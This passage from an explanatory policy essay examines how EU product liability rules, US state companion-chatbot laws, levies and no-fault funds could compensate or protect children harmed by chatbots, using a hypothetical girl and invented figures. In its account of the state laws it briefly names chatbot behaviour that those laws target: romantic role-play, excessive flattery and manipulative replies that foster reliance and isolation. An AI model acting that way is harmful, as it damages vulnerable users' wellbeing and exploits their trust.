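Records help only if courts can get them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives claimants in the EU better access to evidence and, in some cases, lets courts presume what claimants cannot prove. Claimants must otherwise prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they never have to show that the company was careless. Software counts as a product, including AI that runs on a company's servers.

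The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless the company substantially modifies them, so a child who used one chatbot for years may need version records to find out which law covers her. Each country must also pass its own legislation. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline for doing so.

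Suppose the 14-year-old girl from the earlier example lived in an EU country and used a version of product A that the new rules cover. The directive compensates only certain kinds of damage, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which its preamble describes as certified harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy. A diagnosis of social anxiety disorder would probably qualify, but a low rating from her teacher would not. If a fifth of the 4,000 children whom chatbots pushed below the cut-off had a diagnosis, the other 3,200 would have no claim. The directive compensates only people, so the state could not use it to recover its $40 million. An insurer that had paid for a girl's therapy might be able to claim in her place.

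Once she had presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company would have to disclose the relevant evidence it held, within limits that protect trade secrets. If it refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. These rules would help her little if the company had already deleted her logs. But the court would also presume a defect if the law required the product to be able to log its operation and it could not. A record-keeping law would therefore make the directive more useful to her. So would a design law, because the court would also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage she claimed.

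Even if she proved a defect, she would have to show that it caused her condition. Courts must presume that it did when the defect typically causes that kind of damage, judging mainly by similar cases, but there are hardly any such cases for chatbots and social anxiety. They must also presume causation when the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for example because of scientific complexity.

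The directive does not define "likely" as a number. If the earlier figures applied to her condition, the chance that the chatbot caused it would be one third, which few judges would call likely. If her expert ruled out trouble at home as a cause, raising the chance to 56%, the presumption could decide the case in Germany, where judges normally demand much greater certainty. It would add little in Ireland, where "more likely than not" is already enough. In either country, the company could try to rebut the presumption.

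The company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. Because so little research exists on chatbots and social skills, this defense might defeat the earliest claims, unless the country had excluded it for such products. A good study would make the defense much weaker, so companies have little reason to fund one.

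Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, but the limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. If products A and C were both defective and caused the same damage, she could collect the full amount from either company.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* says that, under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume causation and compel companies to disclose evidence. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

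The withdrawn proposal would have helped the girl less than its title suggests. It would have created a presumption linking a company's fault to the AI's output, but she would still have had to prove that the output harmed her. However, it could have covered kinds of damage that the product rules exclude, if national law recognized those kinds of damage.

European politicians still disagree about whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member considers the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sufficient. The AI Act regulates companies but does not provide compensation for people they injure. A report published by Mozilla recommends starting with fault-based liability, with better access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof.

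### Design duties and age limits

A legislature can also regulate a product without deciding whom it has harmed. Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to direct suicidal users to help. Ten add duties toward minors, which generally include reasonable measures to prevent sexual content and emotional dependence. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

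California and New York then passed stricter laws. California's Adam's Law requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and manipulative replies that encourage reliance and isolation. Most of the law takes effect in July 2027. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, such as pretending to be human. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break it.

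To enforce duties like these, a state has to show what the product did, but it doesn't have to measure any child's social skills. In the hypothetical state, a rule that made all three companies adopt the safer design would prevent 2,400 of the 4,000 cases. But legislators have to choose the right features to regulate. If chatbots do harm mainly by replacing time with friends, making them less flattering will change little.

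Time limits deal with displacement more directly, though a generous limit affects few children. The July version of the California bill set a default limit of two hours a day, and hardly any of the children in the earlier phone study averaged that much.

California families can also sue over some violations of Adam's Law. To recover damages, they would still have to show that the violation harmed their child, so the problem of specific causation remains.

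### Levies and no-fault funds

A levy can pay for treatment and prevention without a finding against any company. Since April 2025, licensed gambling companies in Britain have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying winnings, and the money goes to treatment, prevention and research. A similar levy on chatbots could fund the missing studies.

A levy would have to bring in $500 per heavy user to raise $40 million from the 80,000 heavy users in the hypothetical state. Charging every company the same rate per minute would have the same weakness as a simple market-share rule, so the state might offer lower rates to products that do well in independent tests. Legislators can choose the total without proving causation, but if chatbots turned out to be harmless, the levy would be an ordinary tax.

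The best-known American no-fault fund compensates people injured by vaccines. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had helped drive several manufacturers out of the business. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. Families claim against the government and do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or the manufacturer careless. The program presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if an official table lists the injury and it appeared within the time the table allows, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines. For injuries outside the table, the family has to prove causation.

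A table works best for distinctive injuries that appear quickly, unlike poor social skills. If the hypothetical state's table covered any heavy user with a rating below the cut-off, all 12,000 would qualify. At $10,000 each, the fund would pay $120 million for $40 million of harm. Parents would also have a reason to exaggerate their children's use.

The fund could instead pay for services regardless of who had used a chatbot, so no family would have to prove anything about its child's use. With $40 million, it could spend $1,667 on coaching or counseling for each of the state's 24,000 struggling children. The companies would object that chatbots had pushed only 4,000 of them below the cut-off, much as Meta's lawyer objected to New Mexico's program.

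Funds can also cover claims against companies that have failed. The EU directive lets countries compensate people injured by defective products when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue.

### The case against wider liability

Critics of wider liability worry that companies would stop offering some products. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that innovative American technologies have often had limited exposure to lawsuits, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches and most software. The essay also compares tort awards to a casino. It lists social media among the protected technologies, but the plaintiffs in the 2026 trials would cite social media as a reason for more liability.

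Liability can deter too much because a company pays for the harm its product does but earns only part of the benefit. Suppose A's company earns $20 a year from each of its 70,000 young users, or $1.4 million, and expects to owe $15 million for the harm. It would probably exclude minors. Adam's Law makes that choice attractive because a company that excludes them only has to meet the age-check rules and explain how it does so. Children may be better off without the product if the $15 million is accurate, but if it comes from a survey in which loneliness was mistaken for an effect of chatbots, shy children would needlessly lose a chance to practice conversation. Some children would also move to small apps that ignore the rules.

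Small companies may find compliance hardest. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California committee's analysis. If only large companies can afford the audits and lawsuits, A's company could end up with fewer competitors.

The essay's most original proposal would let companies and their customers divide the risk by contract, but it is designed for businesses, and children usually can't make binding contracts. The essay's proposal to protect companies that follow agreed safety practices suits chatbots better. A state could limit damages for companies that kept the records described above and opened them to researchers. But if the agreed practices overlooked a slow harm, the children who suffered it would have little chance of compensation.

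Levies, joint liability and broad presumptions can also take money from companies whose products hurt nobody. If the levy were based on how long minors use a product, a company that makes only a homework helper would pay it even if no child ever confided in the product. Vaccine makers are taxed in a similarly unfair way, but the tax is small, and in return the law protects them from most lawsuits. If chatbot companies paid a levy and could still be sued for the same harm, they might pay for it twice unless courts subtracted the levy from damages.
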